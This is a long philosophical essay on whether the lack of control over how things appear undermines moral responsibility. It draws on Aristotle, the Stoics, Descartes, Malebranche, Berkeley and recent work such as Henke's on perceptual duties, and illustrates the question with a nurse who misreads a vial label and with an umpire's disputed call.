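# Whether lack of control over perception undermines moral agency

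## The question and the terms it needs

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can appropriately hold responsible for what it does. Normal adult human beings may qualify, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, while most people think very young children and non-human animals lack the necessary powers. Moral agents act on appearances. An appearance is how things seem to a subject before the subject accepts or rejects it. For example, a driver brakes because there seems to be a child in the road. People don't choose appearances the way they choose a route to work, yet they praise and blame one another for actions based on them.

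In *Can our social perceptions or cognition be subject to ethical judgement?* (2009), a reader of the website AskPhilosophers imagined a man who sees an innocent black person as dangerous or guilty, in a country whose media portray black people very negatively. The reader asked whether, if people answer only for what they can control, they have enough control over their perceptions to be morally judged for them. The question was about perceiving itself, but the same doubt extends to whatever the man does because of what he sees.

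### The argument in numbered premises

Set out in steps, the doubt becomes an argument, of which Aristotle already discussed a version:

1. An agent is morally responsible only for what it controls, or for what flows from something it controls.
2. What an agent does depends on how things appear to it.
3. An agent does not control how things appear to it.
4. So an agent is not morally responsible for what it does.

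Premise 1 has strong intuitive support. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, wrote that before reflection it seems plausible that people cannot be morally assessed for what is due to factors beyond their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls this idea the "Control Principle" and states it in degrees, so that the less control a person had over something, the less they can be morally judged for it. Everyday judgment does not always fit the principle. Suppose two assassins fire with the same intention and a passing bird deflects one of the bullets. Many people blame the successful assassin more, although neither assassin controlled the bird.

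Premise 2 is ambiguous. It might mean only that appearances are one influence on action among several. That is hard to deny, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because the agent may control the other influences. On a stronger reading, the appearance *settles* what the agent does. The conclusion then follows if we also assume that an agent who does not control one thing does not control whatever that thing settles. Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument about determinism has a similar structure. He reasoned that the remote past and the laws of nature are not up to us, so their consequences, including our present acts, are not up to us.

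Galen Strawson's "Basic Argument" is a closer parallel. He argues that people choose as they do because certain things seem choiceworthy to them. To be responsible for a choice, they would have to be responsible for those things seeming choiceworthy, which would require an earlier choice based on what seemed choiceworthy then, and so on without end. Strawson concludes that nobody is "ultimately" responsible for anything, though people may still be responsible in less demanding senses. Some critics reply that his standard is too strict, and that people who can change themselves over time become responsible for the selves that result.

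### Four points at which control may exist

An agent might control at least four steps between a scene and an act: what they look at, how the input appears to them, whether they assent to that appearance, and what they do.

Choosing what to look at includes both where people turn their eyes and what they keep in mind. Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas describe a man called Randy who promises to buy bourbon on his way to work, starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and drives past the shop. He never decided to break the promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* applies a leading psychological model to the case. In this model, processes below the level of the person assign a value to each thing Randy could attend to, and he then quickly chooses the one with the highest value. Allocating attention is therefore something Randy does,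 according to the model. But if those values were wrong given his own aims, he may also have acted in ignorance, so the model alone does not show whether he is to blame.

Premise 3 is about how the input appears to the viewer. Once light has reached the eye, the viewer has little control over how things look. In a familiar illusion, for example, two lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and found them the same length.

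Assent means accepting an appearance as true, or as a reason to act. Someone who has measured the two lines withholds assent from what she sees. In his account of addiction, Chandra Sripada proposes that many people with addictions have distorted impressions of themselves, of the future and of the relief a drug will bring. They sometimes recognise and correct these impressions, but often fail to. If he is right, control over assent is more or less reliable, rather than simply present or absent.

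Action is separate from assent, because people can act on an appearance they half disbelieve, as when they leave a building during what is probably a false fire alarm. They can also refrain from acting while an appearance persists. The strong reading of premise 2 is true only if the appearance alone determines what a person assents to and does.

### Direct and indirect control

An agent has direct control over something if it can change it immediately, at will, and indirect control if it can change it by taking other steps first. Most people can raise an arm directly. They can sharpen a blurred page only indirectly, by putting on glasses or switching on a lamp. They can also train themselves, over years, to read an X-ray.

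Premise 3 is most plausible as a claim about direct control. But Premise 1 covers whatever *flows from* something the agent controls, and how things look to the agent may well do so if putting on glasses would have improved it. A defender of the argument must therefore also deny that agents have indirect control over appearances, or explain why such control does not count.

Assent raises the same problem of control if it means belief. Many philosophers accept doxastic involuntarism, the thesis that people cannot decide at will what to believe. James Montmarquet disagrees. He argues that a person can directly control how carefully he whistles and thereby control the whistling, and that a person who controls how carefully he forms a belief likewise controls the belief. Michael Zimmerman answers that whistling is an action, whereas believing is a state, which may result from taking care but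 is not something one does. If Zimmerman is right, people have no more direct control over belief than over appearances, and the argument that lack of control over perception undermines moral agency could be repeated for belief. His objection has less force against assent in the sense of treating an appearance as a reason to act.

### The control condition, the knowledge condition and tracing

Philosophers usually place two conditions on responsibility for an act. The agent must have had adequate control over it, and must have known or been aware of certain things about it. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives an example in which someone seems to meet the first condition but may not meet the second. John presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John moved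 his finger freely, so he seems to meet the control condition. But if he took the button for a light switch, he did not know he was starting a treadmill. Philosophers have suggested four things he may need to be aware of, all of them disputed: the act itself under a suitable description, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives.

Errors of perception at first seem to be failures of knowledge, whereas the numbered argument is about control. Philosophers disagree about how separate the two are. The usual view is that they are distinct, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* report that Alfred Mele, Neil Levy and others treat the knowledge condition as part of the control condition. Nagel likewise counts ignorance of the circumstances as one way of lacking control.

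Ignorance does not always clear a person of blame. John may have thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread, or walked past a warning sign above the button. Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves the agent without a true belief about the wrongness of what he does later. Blaming John for the treadmill because he threw away the booklet is an example of tracing, which bases responsibility for an uncontrolled state on an earlier controlled choice that led to it. People reason the same way about a drunk driver who could no longer steer but could have stopped drinking.

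Tracing has to end somewhere. If John threw the booklet away without realising that it mattered, he was ignorant at that moment too, and blame for discarding it seems to require a still earlier fault. Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen conclude that the chain must reach an act that the agent performed while believing it to be wrong, all things considered. Such acts are probably uncommon, so if Zimmerman and Rosen are right, most ordinary blame for ignorant wrongdoing is a mistake. Several philosophers reply that the agent is sufficiently aware if the belief is in the background of the mind. William FitzPatrick locates the fault in vices such as laziness and arrogance, provided that one could reasonably have expected the agent to do better. These replies preserve tracing, but they allow blame for a faulty appearance even where nobody ever knowingly chose to risk it.

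### Excuse and exemption

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) divides the considerations that soften resentment into two groups. The first includes pleas such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed". Someone who accepts such a plea still sees the agent as fully responsible in general, but stops blaming him for this one injury. The second includes "He's only a child" and "He was acting under post-hypnotic suggestion". Someone who accepts one of these sees the agent himself differently, temporarily or permanently, and tends towards what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which one manages, treats or trains a person but cannot really quarrel with him.

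Gary Watson later supplied the terms now in general use, "excuse" and "exemption". An excuse removes or lessens blame for one act without changing the agent's standing as someone others can blame, while an exemption removes that standing.

The line between excuse and exemption is not sharp. Murphy and Washington (2022), in *Agency in Mental Illness and Cognitive Disability*, point out that the incapacities behind an exemption can be temporary, partial or confined to one domain. A person with a circumscribed delusion may draw long chains of inference from a premise that almost anyone else would reject. Benjamin Kozuch and Michael McKenna, whose work they discuss, treat some brief psychotic episodes as excuses, so the person may afterwards owe an apology or some other repair. Strawson put "He wasn't himself" among the considerations that temporarily suspend our ordinary attitudes.

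This division splits the question of whether lack of control over perception undermines moral agency into two. The first is whether the lack of control excuses a particular act. The second is whether it removes agency, so that the being was never open to blame. The answers can differ, since a person who shoots at what looks to him like an attacking wolf may have an excellent excuse and still be a full moral agent.

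The numbered argument bears on both questions because premise 3 applies to everyone. If lack of control over appearances excused one act, it would excuse every act, and an excuse that covers every act is hard to distinguish from an exemption. P. F. Strawson resisted a similar inference from determinism by arguing that abnormality could not be "the universal condition". Paul Russell objected that normal people might all be incapacitated in a way that matters to responsibility. Russell's point also applies to perception, since the numbered argument does not assume that the perceiver is abnormal. Anyone who rejects its conclusion must therefore dispute a premise or the inference.

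### One nurse, four causes

A nurse has to give a patient a certain drug. She picks up a vial whose label seems to her to show the right name, and injects the contents. It is the wrong drug, and the patient is harmed. In each of the following versions, her intention, how the label looks to her and the movement of her hand are the same, and only what makes the label look that way varies.

(a) *The manufacturer misprinted the label.* The nurse reads the label correctly, and the error occurred before she looked at it. This version tests premise 1, and in particular whether control is the right thing to ask about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on empirical approaches has a similar case, in which a doctor checks a patient's chart that gives the wrong blood type because of a rare laboratory error. She plausibly has an excuse. Those who treat knowledge and control as separate conditions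 would say that she lacked knowledge but had all the control she needed, whereas on Nagel's view her ignorance was itself a lack of control.

(b) *The nurse left her glasses at home.* She cannot make the letters any sharper as she reads, but she could have picked up the glasses that morning or asked a colleague on the ward to read the label. The case tests premise 3, because her control was indirect, and also the words "flows from" in premise 1. It resembles the companion case of a doctor who skips the chart because she is in a hurry to get to her golf club. If the nurse noticed that she had no glasses and carried on, she took a known risk. If she forgot them, she is closer to Randy and his bourbon, and how far tracing applies to her depends on whether knowledge she was not thinking of at the time counts as awareness.

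(c) *The nurse hallucinates the name.* No printer or optician caused the error, and she may have had no earlier opportunity to prevent it. Premise 3 looks strongest here, so the argument depends mainly on premise 2. Did the appearance settle what she did, or could she still have noticed that the vial was the wrong colour and stopped? The answer may also determine whether she is excused or exempted. An isolated hallucination in an otherwise clear mind leaves her able to weigh reasons. Murphy and Washington describe florid psychosis, by contrast, as disrupting executive function, memory, attention and even the senses. They add that medicine offers people no sure way to prevent it and so gain indirect control over it.

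(d) *Someone else uses a device to alter what she sees.* The nurse has no more control over what she sees than in the isolated hallucination, but now another person does. This version also tests premise 1. If only *her* control matters, the verdict on her should be the same as in (c). Anyone who judges her differently is relying on something besides her control. In Derk Pereboom's best-known manipulation case, neuroscientists steer a man's reasoning until he decides to kill. Pereboom argues that the man is not responsible, and that nobody in a deterministic world is either. The nurse's device is more limited, since it changes what she sees but not her values or reasoning. Whether she agreed to wear it also matters, because tracing is possible if she did.

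### Which evidence bears on which premise

Premise 1 is a moral claim, so measurement alone could not settle it. Philosophical argument bears on it most directly. Court cases and old stories of people deceived by gods or demons show how communities have applied it or declined to, and studies of blame show what people now believe about it, but not whether they are right. Control theory, the engineering study of systems that keep a quantity steady, bears on premise 2 because it offers a different account of how perception and action depend on each other. Premise 3 is largely empirical. Laboratory and clinical measurements can show how much people alter what they perceive, by what steps and how reliably, and experiments on language models address a comparable question about systems that do not choose their inputs. Incidents with deployed AI systems resemble versions (a) and (d) of the nurse's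 case, because people often had some control over what reached the system.

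## Ancient and early modern arguments about appearances and assent

Premise 3 of the numbered argument, that agents do not control how things appear to them, was familiar in Athens in the fourth century BC. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle imagines an opponent who says that everyone pursues what appears good to them, but that people "have no control over the appearance". A person's character determines which ends look good to them. A miser sees a growing pile of money as worth having and a generous man does not, and according to the opponent neither chose how he sees it. The Greek word for appearance here is *phantasia*, which the Stoics later made a technical term.

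### Aristotle on the apparent good

The objection comes late in a chapter where Aristotle argues that virtue and vice depend on us. Earlier in the chapter, he observes that lawmakers punish and reward people for what they do, whereas nobody tries to persuade anyone not to feel heat or hunger. Lawmakers even punish ignorance when the offender brought it on himself, and they double the penalty for offences committed while drunk. An offender might plead that he is the careless type. Aristotle answers that he made himself careless by the way he lived, much as athletes form themselves by practice. He may be unable to change now. Aristotle compares him to someone who cannot call back a stone he has thrown, even though it was up to him whether to throw it.

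Aristotle's reply to the objection about appearances depends on whether people are responsible for their characters. If they are somehow responsible, then they are also somehow responsible for what appears good to them, since character determines it. If they are not, and nature gives each person at birth a kind of eye for the good, sharp or dull, then nobody is responsible for doing wrong, because wrongdoers merely mistake the end. But the good man was born with his eye as well, so his virtue is no more voluntary than the bad man's vice. Aristotle adds that even if nature did fix people's ends, good and bad people alike would still choose their steps towards them. Most people accept that virtue is voluntary, so they should accept the same of vice.

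The second branch shows only that praise and blame are either both justified or both unjustified, so a sceptic can accept it and still deny that anyone is responsible for anything. But it does count against a common half-way position, in which people take credit for their good acts and attribute their bad ones to circumstances. Aristotle mocks this position elsewhere, describing someone who claims his noble acts as his own but blames his disgraceful ones on the pleasant things that tempted him.

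The first branch is a case of tracing, and it faces much the same regress as the one in Galen Strawson's argument. The acts that formed a man's character followed what appeared good to him at the time, and the series goes back to habits that parents and teachers instilled in childhood. Aristotle could hardly deny this, since he agrees with Plato that people need the right upbringing from an early age to enjoy the right things. He does say that only an utterly senseless person could fail to know that repeated acts form character. That helps against someone who claims he never saw the change coming, but less against someone who foresaw that he would become hard and thought hardness fine, because the misleading appearance was already in place.

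Aristotle's claim is modest, though. He writes that people help to make their characters "in some way", and that they control only the beginnings of their habits, which then grow as imperceptibly as a disease. He does not claim that people have the ultimate responsibility Strawson demands. If partial responsibility is enough for blame, an adult who has had years to act otherwise may be responsible enough, and one who had few such chances will be less responsible.

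How much an adult can do about a bad appearance also depends on what produces it, and Aristotle's readers disagree about that. Jessica Moss argues that *phantasia* is a non-rational capacity that presents ends as pleasant on the basis of past pleasures, so someone with good habits needs no reasoning to discern good ends. Hämäläinen, in *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, defends the older view that discerning good ends takes reason, and objects that Moss's interpretation leaves Aristotle with incoherent views about moral responsibility. It seems that a person can correct a bad appearance only by slowly changing what he enjoys if Moss is right, but can also correct it by reasoning if Hämäläinen is.

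### Wrong ends and wrong objects

The nurse with the vial makes another sort of mistake. Her aim, the patient's health, is good, but she is wrong about what is in her hand. Aristotle treats such errors separately. Someone may mistake a son for an enemy, as Merope does in a play by Euripides, think that a sharp spear has a button on its point, or kill a person with a drug meant to save him. Aristotle calls such an act involuntary if the person who did it is sorry afterwards, and "not-voluntary" otherwise. People pity and pardon those who act involuntarily. They do not pardon someone for being ignorant of what he ought to do, since Aristotle thinks vice consists in that ignorance.

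So the reply about character covers mistakes about ends. A mistake about an object excuses the agent because he did not know what he was doing, but this excuse has limits. Aristotle says that we pity a man who was born blind but censure one who ruined his sight by drinking. He would presumably pardon the nurse whose vial had a misprinted label, and ask the nurse who left her glasses at home whether she could have been more careful.

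Some errors are hard to classify as either pardonable or blameworthy. The AskPhilosophers reader imagined a man who sees an innocent black person as dangerous. The man is wrong about a particular person, which would normally be a ground for pardon, but his error comes from a general way of seeing people that he has absorbed and perhaps indulged. Aristotle describes a similar case in *On Dreams*, where a slight resemblance is enough to make a frightened coward think he sees his enemies coming. He does not say there whether the coward should get Merope's pardon or the blame that goes with cowardice.

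### The Stoics on appearance and assent

The Stoics, whose school began around 300 BC, largely conceded premise 3 and placed control at the next step, assent. In *Noctes Atticae*, written in the second century AD and translated by John Rolfe in 1927, Gellius describes a Stoic philosopher who turned pale during a storm at sea. The philosopher later explained his pallor by showing Gellius a passage from the teachings of Epictetus, who taught Stoicism around AD 100, as recorded by his pupil Arrian. Epictetus taught that appearances are "neither voluntary nor controlled by the will", whereas assent is voluntary. A sudden crash or news of danger shakes even a wise man before his reason can act. A moment later the wise man declines to agree that anything dreadful is happening, while the foolish man agrees.

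The Stoics held that every human action requires assent to an appearance. According to Shogry's *Psychological Disease and Action-Guiding Impressions in Early Stoicism*, an appearance that prompts action has content such as "it is fitting for me to drink this glass of wine". If the agent assents to it, she thereby forms an impulse to drink, which either is the action or produces it. If she withholds assent, she forms no impulse. On this theory, then, the strong reading of premise 2, that the appearance alone settles what the agent does, is false.

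Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the later third century BC, held that fate determines everything. Critics objected that the law then punishes criminals unjustly, because fate drives them to their crimes. Chrysippus answered by comparing the agent to a stone cylinder on a slope. A push starts it moving, but it keeps rolling because of its own shape, whereas a square block would soon stop. *Chrysippus’ cylinder*, an essay for modern Stoics, quotes a passage from Cicero's *On Fate* that applies the comparison to perception. The appearance stamps itself on the mind, as the push starts the cylinder, but assent is up to us.

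The comparison puts a cause of the action inside the agent. If two people see the same unguarded purse and only one takes it, the difference lies in them. But a cylinder does not choose its shape, and Gellius reports Chrysippus as saying that minds which nature has made sound easily withstand the pressure of fate, while crude and uneducated minds go wrong under slight pressure or none. This brings back Aristotle's regress. Chrysippus evidently thought it enough that wrongdoers act on their own impulse, and he rejected fate as an excuse for crime. Cicero thought Chrysippus had failed to escape the difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chrysippus* mentions the common view that he was a kind of compatibilist, someone who thinks that freedom and determinism can both be real. The cylinder comparison is unlikely to persuade readers who reject compatibilism.

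Epictetus turned the theory into a daily practice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus*, he taught that our power lies in using appearances correctly. Stojanovic, in *Epictetus and Moral Apprehensive Impressions in Stoicism*, quotes an exercise in which the student treats each piece of news as a question to answer. Told that someone's son has died or that Caesar has condemned a man, the student replies that this lies outside the sphere of choice, so it is not bad. Told that the man has borne his sentence nobly, the student replies that this lies within the sphere of choice and is good. Such practice gives people indirect control over their assent.

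How much control people have at the moment of assenting is less clear, because Epictetus also insists that nobody can assent to what appears false. In *That we ought not to be angry with men*, a chapter of his *Discourses*, he asks his listener to believe in the daytime that it is night, and the listener cannot. He adds that nobody can think a thing useful to himself and not choose it. Medea killed her children because revenge on her husband appeared more profitable to her than sparing them, and Epictetus asks what she could have followed other than that appearance. He concludes that she deserves pity, as blind and lame people do. In another chapter, *That we ought not to be angry with the erring*, he extends the point to withholding assent, which he says comes from feeling that a matter is uncertain.

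Here Epictetus comes close to the strong reading of premise 2. Bailly's course notes *The Will, Bodies and Minds, Autonomy*, based on a book by Tad Brennan, deal with the tension by limiting what it means for assent to be free. An agent cannot help assenting to whatever she is disposed to think true or useful, but nothing outside her can compel the assent, and someone else in her place might have refused it. On this interpretation, the appearance and her whole state of mind together settle what she does, but the appearance alone does not. This fits Epictetus's claim that Medea would not have acted as she did if someone had shown her plainly that she was deceived. She could still respond to reasons, and in that respect she remains a moral agent, whether or not anger at her is appropriate.

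### Appearances that nobody can tell apart

Even complete control over assent would protect people from error only if they could tell which appearances to refuse. The Stoics believed that some appearances, called "apprehensive" impressions, guarantee their own truth. Stojanovic identifies three requirements for such an impression: a real object causes it, it represents the object's properties correctly, and it is of a kind that could not have come from anything else. The sage, the Stoics' ideal of a perfectly wise person, assents only to apprehensive impressions.

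Their opponents were the philosophers of Plato's Academy, which had turned to scepticism under Arcesilaus in the third century BC. They attacked the requirement that the impression could have had no other source. If the sage sees Castor and accepts that this is Castor, he is right. But if Castor's twin Polydeuces had been standing there, the sage would have had an impression just like it and would have been wrong. The Academics claimed that every true appearance has a possible false double, and they cited dreams and madness as well as twins. By the Stoics' own standards the sage must never risk an error, so he should suspend judgement rather than assent to anything.

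The Stoics answered that no two objects are exactly alike, and that an apprehensive impression captures whatever is unique to its object. But this does not show that human eyes register every difference. Diogenes Laertius, the ancient biographer of philosophers, tells how King Ptolemy set wax pomegranates before the Stoic Sphaerus. They fooled Sphaerus, and the king cried out that he had assented to a false appearance. Sphaerus replied that he had assented only to the claim that it was *reasonable* to think they were pomegranates. This defends his conduct as a Stoic, but it means that correct assent will not always lead to the correct act.

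A misprinted label on a vial can look exactly like a correct one. If the nurse assented only when she could not be wrong, she would never inject anything, and her patients would suffer. The Stoics similarly objected to the Academy that a person who never assents can never act. Carneades, who led the Academy in the second century BC, replied that one can act on an appearance that is merely persuasive, after checking it as far as the occasion allows. In an example preserved by Sextus Empiricus, a man sees a coil of rope in a dark room, takes it for a snake and jumps over it. He then turns back and notices that it is not moving, but since cold can make snakes sluggish, he also prods it with a stick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, Carneades put forward such positions for the sake of argument and probably did not hold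 them himself.

Whoever held it, the proposal suggests judging people who act on an appearance by whether they checked it as carefully as the stakes required and the time allowed. Acting on a false appearance is not enough to make someone blameworthy, since even a careful person may be unable to detect the falsehood. The nurse with the misprinted vial met this standard if she read the label properly and had no reason to be suspicious.

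### Whether the agent's own reason shapes the appearance

Shogry argues that the early Stoics thought an adult forms appearances in the reasoning part of the soul, using the concepts she already has. When a trained musician and a novice listen to the same piece, the musician hears a melody in the Dorian mode and the novice hears a sad song. On the usual picture of Stoicism, by contrast, the appearance arrives from outside and the agent begins to contribute only afterwards.

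False beliefs about what is good also affect appearances, but for the worse. Shogry imagines a wine-lover and a money-lover, each offered a glass of Merlot at breakfast. On Shogry's interpretation, drinking it appears fitting only to the wine-lover. The thought of drinking at that hour does not even occur to the money-lover, who therefore has no such appearance to withhold assent from.

If Shogry is right, the Stoics would have had to qualify premise 3. An agent's past assents helped to form her concepts, and those concepts affect how things look to her now. She therefore has some indirect control over appearances and may be partly to blame for a bad one. There is less evidence for this than for the role of assent. Shogry assembles it from scattered reports and concedes that one relevant passage of Epictetus is indeterminate. *What do our impressions say?* (Shogry 2018) also defends the underlying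 thesis about concepts against Richard Sorabji, who holds that a Stoic impression conveys only raw sensation.

The same interpretation makes the check on appearances less reliable. A man who believes that a certain group is dangerous sees menace in a stranger's face. The appearance passes when he checks it against his beliefs, because the belief that distorted it is also the one he uses to test it. That belief may come partly from his childhood or from heredity, which Shogry notes the early Stoics recognised as influences on character. Like Medea, he may need someone else to show him the mistake.

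### Descartes on judging beyond what is clear

Descartes returned to the division between appearance and assent in the fourth of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), where he asks how a person created by a good God can make mistakes. He had already noted that he feels the heat of a fire whether he wants to or not. In his account of error, the intellect presents ideas, and nobody errs merely by having an idea. Judgment also requires an act of the will, which affirms or denies something. The will can affirm anything, but the intellect grasps only a limited range of things clearly, and people go wrong when they affirm what they do not perceive clearly and distinctly. They can avoid this by withholding judgment, and someone who fails to do so misuses his freedom even if he happens to guess right.

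Descartes puts the fault in the way a person judges, whether or not the judgment turns out to be true. But he holds that when he perceives something very clearly, his will cannot refuse to affirm it. He considers himself all the more free in such cases, because his own understanding moves him rather than an outside force. He regards being equally able to go either way as the lowest grade of freedom.

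Spinoza, in his *Ethics* (1677), denied that there is any separate power to suspend judgement. He argued that a person who suspends judgement simply perceives that he does not have an adequate grasp of the matter. Epictetus had come near to this view when he traced suspension to a feeling of uncertainty. If Spinoza is right, whether people hold back depends on how things appear to them, so they do not have complete control over assent either. They may still have something valuable, a mind in which doubts tend to arise when there are grounds for them.

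### Malebranche and Berkeley on passive sensation

Two philosophers who thought that God produces all our sensations accepted premise 3 more fully than anyone else has. Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest, argued in *The Search after Truth* (1674–75) that God is the only true cause. When a thorn pricks a finger, God produces the pain on the occasion of the change in the body, and neither the thorn nor the mind produces it. God also produces what Malebranche called natural judgements, such as the immediate impression of how far away a thing is. These occur in people without their help and even against their will.

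Malebranche nevertheless held people responsible for error and sin. He thought that God gives everyone a general inclination towards the true and the good, but that each person chooses whether to consent to a particular appearance or keep looking. His rule was to withhold full consent until a proposition is so evident that refusing it would bring inner pain and the reproaches of one's own reason. He thought that God gave people senses to preserve their bodies, and that people go wrong when they rely on the senses to learn what things are like in themselves.

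Consent poses a difficulty for Malebranche, because it seems to be an event and he held that God causes every event. He answered that the mind produces nothing new when it consents, but merely stops and rests content with the good in front of it when it could have searched further. This is hard to accept, because if a person can be blamed for stopping, then stopping seems to be something the person brings about.

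George Berkeley, an Irish philosopher, went further and denied that matter exists outside minds. In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), he observed that when he opens his eyes in daylight he cannot choose whether he sees or what comes into view, whereas he can call up and dismiss imaginary scenes as he likes. He concluded that another mind, God's, produces what he senses. In his *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), Hylas objects that this makes God the author of murder. Philonous, who speaks for Berkeley, replies that guilt lies in the will's departure from reason and religion, not in the outward movement, since a soldier in battle may make the same movement as a murderer. He adds that human beings have limited powers that their own wills direct. Berkeley treats error in a similar way. A man who sees an oar in the water as bent is not mistaken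 about what he immediately sees, but he is mistaken if he infers that the oar would also look bent out of the water.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Because the numbered argument clears everyone of blame, Malebranche and Berkeley would have concluded that it contains a mistake, though Galen Strawson would not be troubled. The objection that the argument proves too much is stronger in another form. Suppose a poisoner reads the label correctly, knows what is in the vial and injects it in order to kill. He has no more control over how the label looks than the nurse has. If lack of control over appearances excused her, it would also excuse him, even though his perception was accurate and served his purpose. The nurse's excuse is instead that the label misled her and she had no good way of finding out.

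Berkeley used his contrast between seeing and imagining to argue for the existence of God, but it also bears on agency. If the nurse could make a label read however she wished, she would learn nothing about the vial by reading it. To act for reasons, people need appearances that depend on the world and don't change with their wishes, so lack of direct control over perception is part of what makes moral agency possible. Problems arise when appearances depend on something other than the relevant facts, such as a fever or, in many old stories, a god.

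### Agents who cannot hold back, or have no time to

The Stoic reply works only for beings that can question an appearance. As Shogry explains, the Stoics thought that young children and other animals have only non-rational appearances, which lack the sentence-like content that an adult can accept as true or reject. On this theory, they are exempt from blame. Aristotle drew a different distinction, saying that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose, because choice requires deliberation. Neither account relies on a difference in control over perception, since an adult has no more control than a dog over what comes into sight.

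Adults sometimes cannot withhold assent either. A mathematician who follows a proof cannot doubt its conclusion, and a patient may be equally unable to doubt a delusion. Descartes would call the mathematician free, since he affirms what he understands. The mathematician would also stop affirming the conclusion if someone showed him a flaw in the proof, whereas the patient may keep his belief whatever anyone shows him. This suggests that the assent reply should rest on reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ, rather than on a power to suspend judgement at will. A nurse who hallucinates the name on a vial still has that capacity if she would put the vial down on noticing that the liquid was the wrong colour. She would lack it, at least in this matter and while the condition lasted, if no evidence could change her mind.

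Shortage of time is a different problem, because the agent has the capacity but no chance to use it. The Stoics did not count the philosopher's pallor in the storm as a fault, and classed such reactions as *propatheiai*, which Robertson, in *Epictetus*, translates as "proto-passions". But they also held that nobody acts without assent. If a guard fires at a sudden noise, then on their view his pounding heart is a proto-passion, but the shot, if it is an action at all, required his assent. If the shot is the only evidence that he assented, the theory gives us no way to tell whether he could have stopped himself.

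Aristotle thought that sudden acts are voluntary but not chosen after deliberation. He also thought that sudden danger reveals courage better than foreseen danger, because a man has no time to calculate and must act from his character. The guard's shot may likewise reveal a good deal about him. Whether he is to blame for what it reveals depends on how he came to be that way, which is the earlier question about upbringing.

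At the end of the *Meditations*, Descartes admitted that the need to act often leaves no time for careful examination, so human life is liable to error about particular things. He meant his rule about withholding judgment to apply to the search for truth. He had given different advice for practical life in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637). There he compares himself to a traveller lost in a forest, who does better to walk steadily in one direction than to wander about or stand still. Someone who must act at once can therefore act on a doubtful appearance without fault.

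Such a person has control only beforehand. Epictetus had his students rehearse their answers so that they would be ready when bad news came. A driver who swerves to avoid a plastic bag that looks like a child cannot examine the appearance first, but she could have slowed down a minute earlier. If she was already driving at a sensible speed, neither Epictetus nor Descartes gives us a reason to blame her.

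## Present-day philosophical accounts of responsibility for perception

The driver who mistakes a plastic bag for a child could only have taken precautions in advance. Other people can do more, because even in the last seconds they choose where to stand, what to look at and what to listen for. Some philosophers now argue that people have duties about these choices, and that a belief can be faulty because of how the person came to see what she saw.

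### An umpire and a novice

On 2 June 2010 the baseball pitcher Armando Galarraga needed one more out to complete a perfect game, in which no opposing batter reaches base. Only 23 of roughly 218,000 Major League games have been perfect. The batter, Jason Donald, hit the ball along the ground, and Galarraga ran to first base, caught a team-mate's throw and touched the base while Donald was still a full stride away. The umpire, Jim Joyce, ruled that Donald had got there first, but apologised after the game.

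Umpires learn a simple technique for these plays, which is to watch the base and listen for the ball hitting the glove. Henke (2024), in *Responsibility and Perception*, supposes that Joyce failed to use it, and defends two principles that would explain what was wrong with his belief:

- *Responsibility.* A person forms an experience responsibly, with respect to some subject matter, just in case she does what she epistemically ought to do to make the experience apt for that subject matter.
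- *Downgrade.* If a person bases a belief about the world only on an experience that she formed irresponsibly with respect to the relevant subject matter, the belief is unjustified.

An apt experience strikes a suitable balance between being informative and being reliable. A person "epistemically" ought to do something if she owes it as someone trying to know the truth, whatever her practical aims.

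Henke then imagines a novice who stands where Joyce stood, has the same sights and sounds available, attends to them in the same way and forms the same false belief. The novice has never heard of the technique and is not acting as an umpire. Henke holds that the novice's belief is justified and Joyce's is not, because Joyce knows how to look at such plays and his role entitles others to expect him to look that way.

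Most theories of justification do not easily distinguish Joyce from the novice. The two had the same evidence about the play and used the same process, so they were equally reliable. Experts apply techniques like Joyce's from habit, and Henke thinks Joyce may have had no way of telling that he had skipped his. If so, these theories cannot distinguish the two by saying that Joyce knew of his lapse and should have distrusted his eyes. On Henke's account, Joyce's belief would have been unjustified even if he had made the right call by luck.

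The argument depends on the verdict that the two beliefs differ in justification, which Henke admits many readers will find implausible. A critic could say that Joyce's belief was as justified as the novice's and that Joyce merely broke a professional rule. Likewise, a factory inspector may be sure that an untested widget works, since only one in a million fails, but still should not sign the form. Henke replies that the inspector could properly tell a friend that the widget works, whereas Joyce should not tell a friend that Donald was safe, and should not even have believed it. This reply will probably not persuade someone who thinks that the same evidence always justifies the same belief. But the dispute matters less for blame than for the theory of knowledge, because both sides agree that Joyce had a duty about how to look.

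Henke assumes only that people have a limited influence over their experiences, through where they place themselves and how they direct their attention. He does not assume that they control whether they have an experience, or that they control all of its causes. So even if premise 3 of the numbered argument, that agents do not control how things appear to them, is true of direct control, Joyce could still have looked badly.

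### From an unjustified belief to moral blame

Henke's thesis is about the justification of belief. He says there is some reason to blame experts who fail in their perceptual duties, but offers no theory of when such blame is fitting. An unjustified belief about a runner's foot wrongs nobody until someone acts on it.

Blaming Joyce morally for the ruling requires four further conditions. He must have had a moral duty to the players to look properly, not just an epistemic one. He must have been able to use the technique at that moment. His failure to use it must help to explain the bad call, since a careless look that changed nothing would be a different sort of fault. And he must have met some version of the knowledge condition. This last condition is a problem because Henke's argument relies on the possibility that Joyce may not have known he was looking the wrong way. Zimmerman and Rosen,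 who trace blame for ignorance back to a knowing wrong, would excuse him unless he had, for example, knowingly neglected his training. FitzPatrick requires less, and could blame Joyce if he had grown complacent and could reasonably have been expected to do better.

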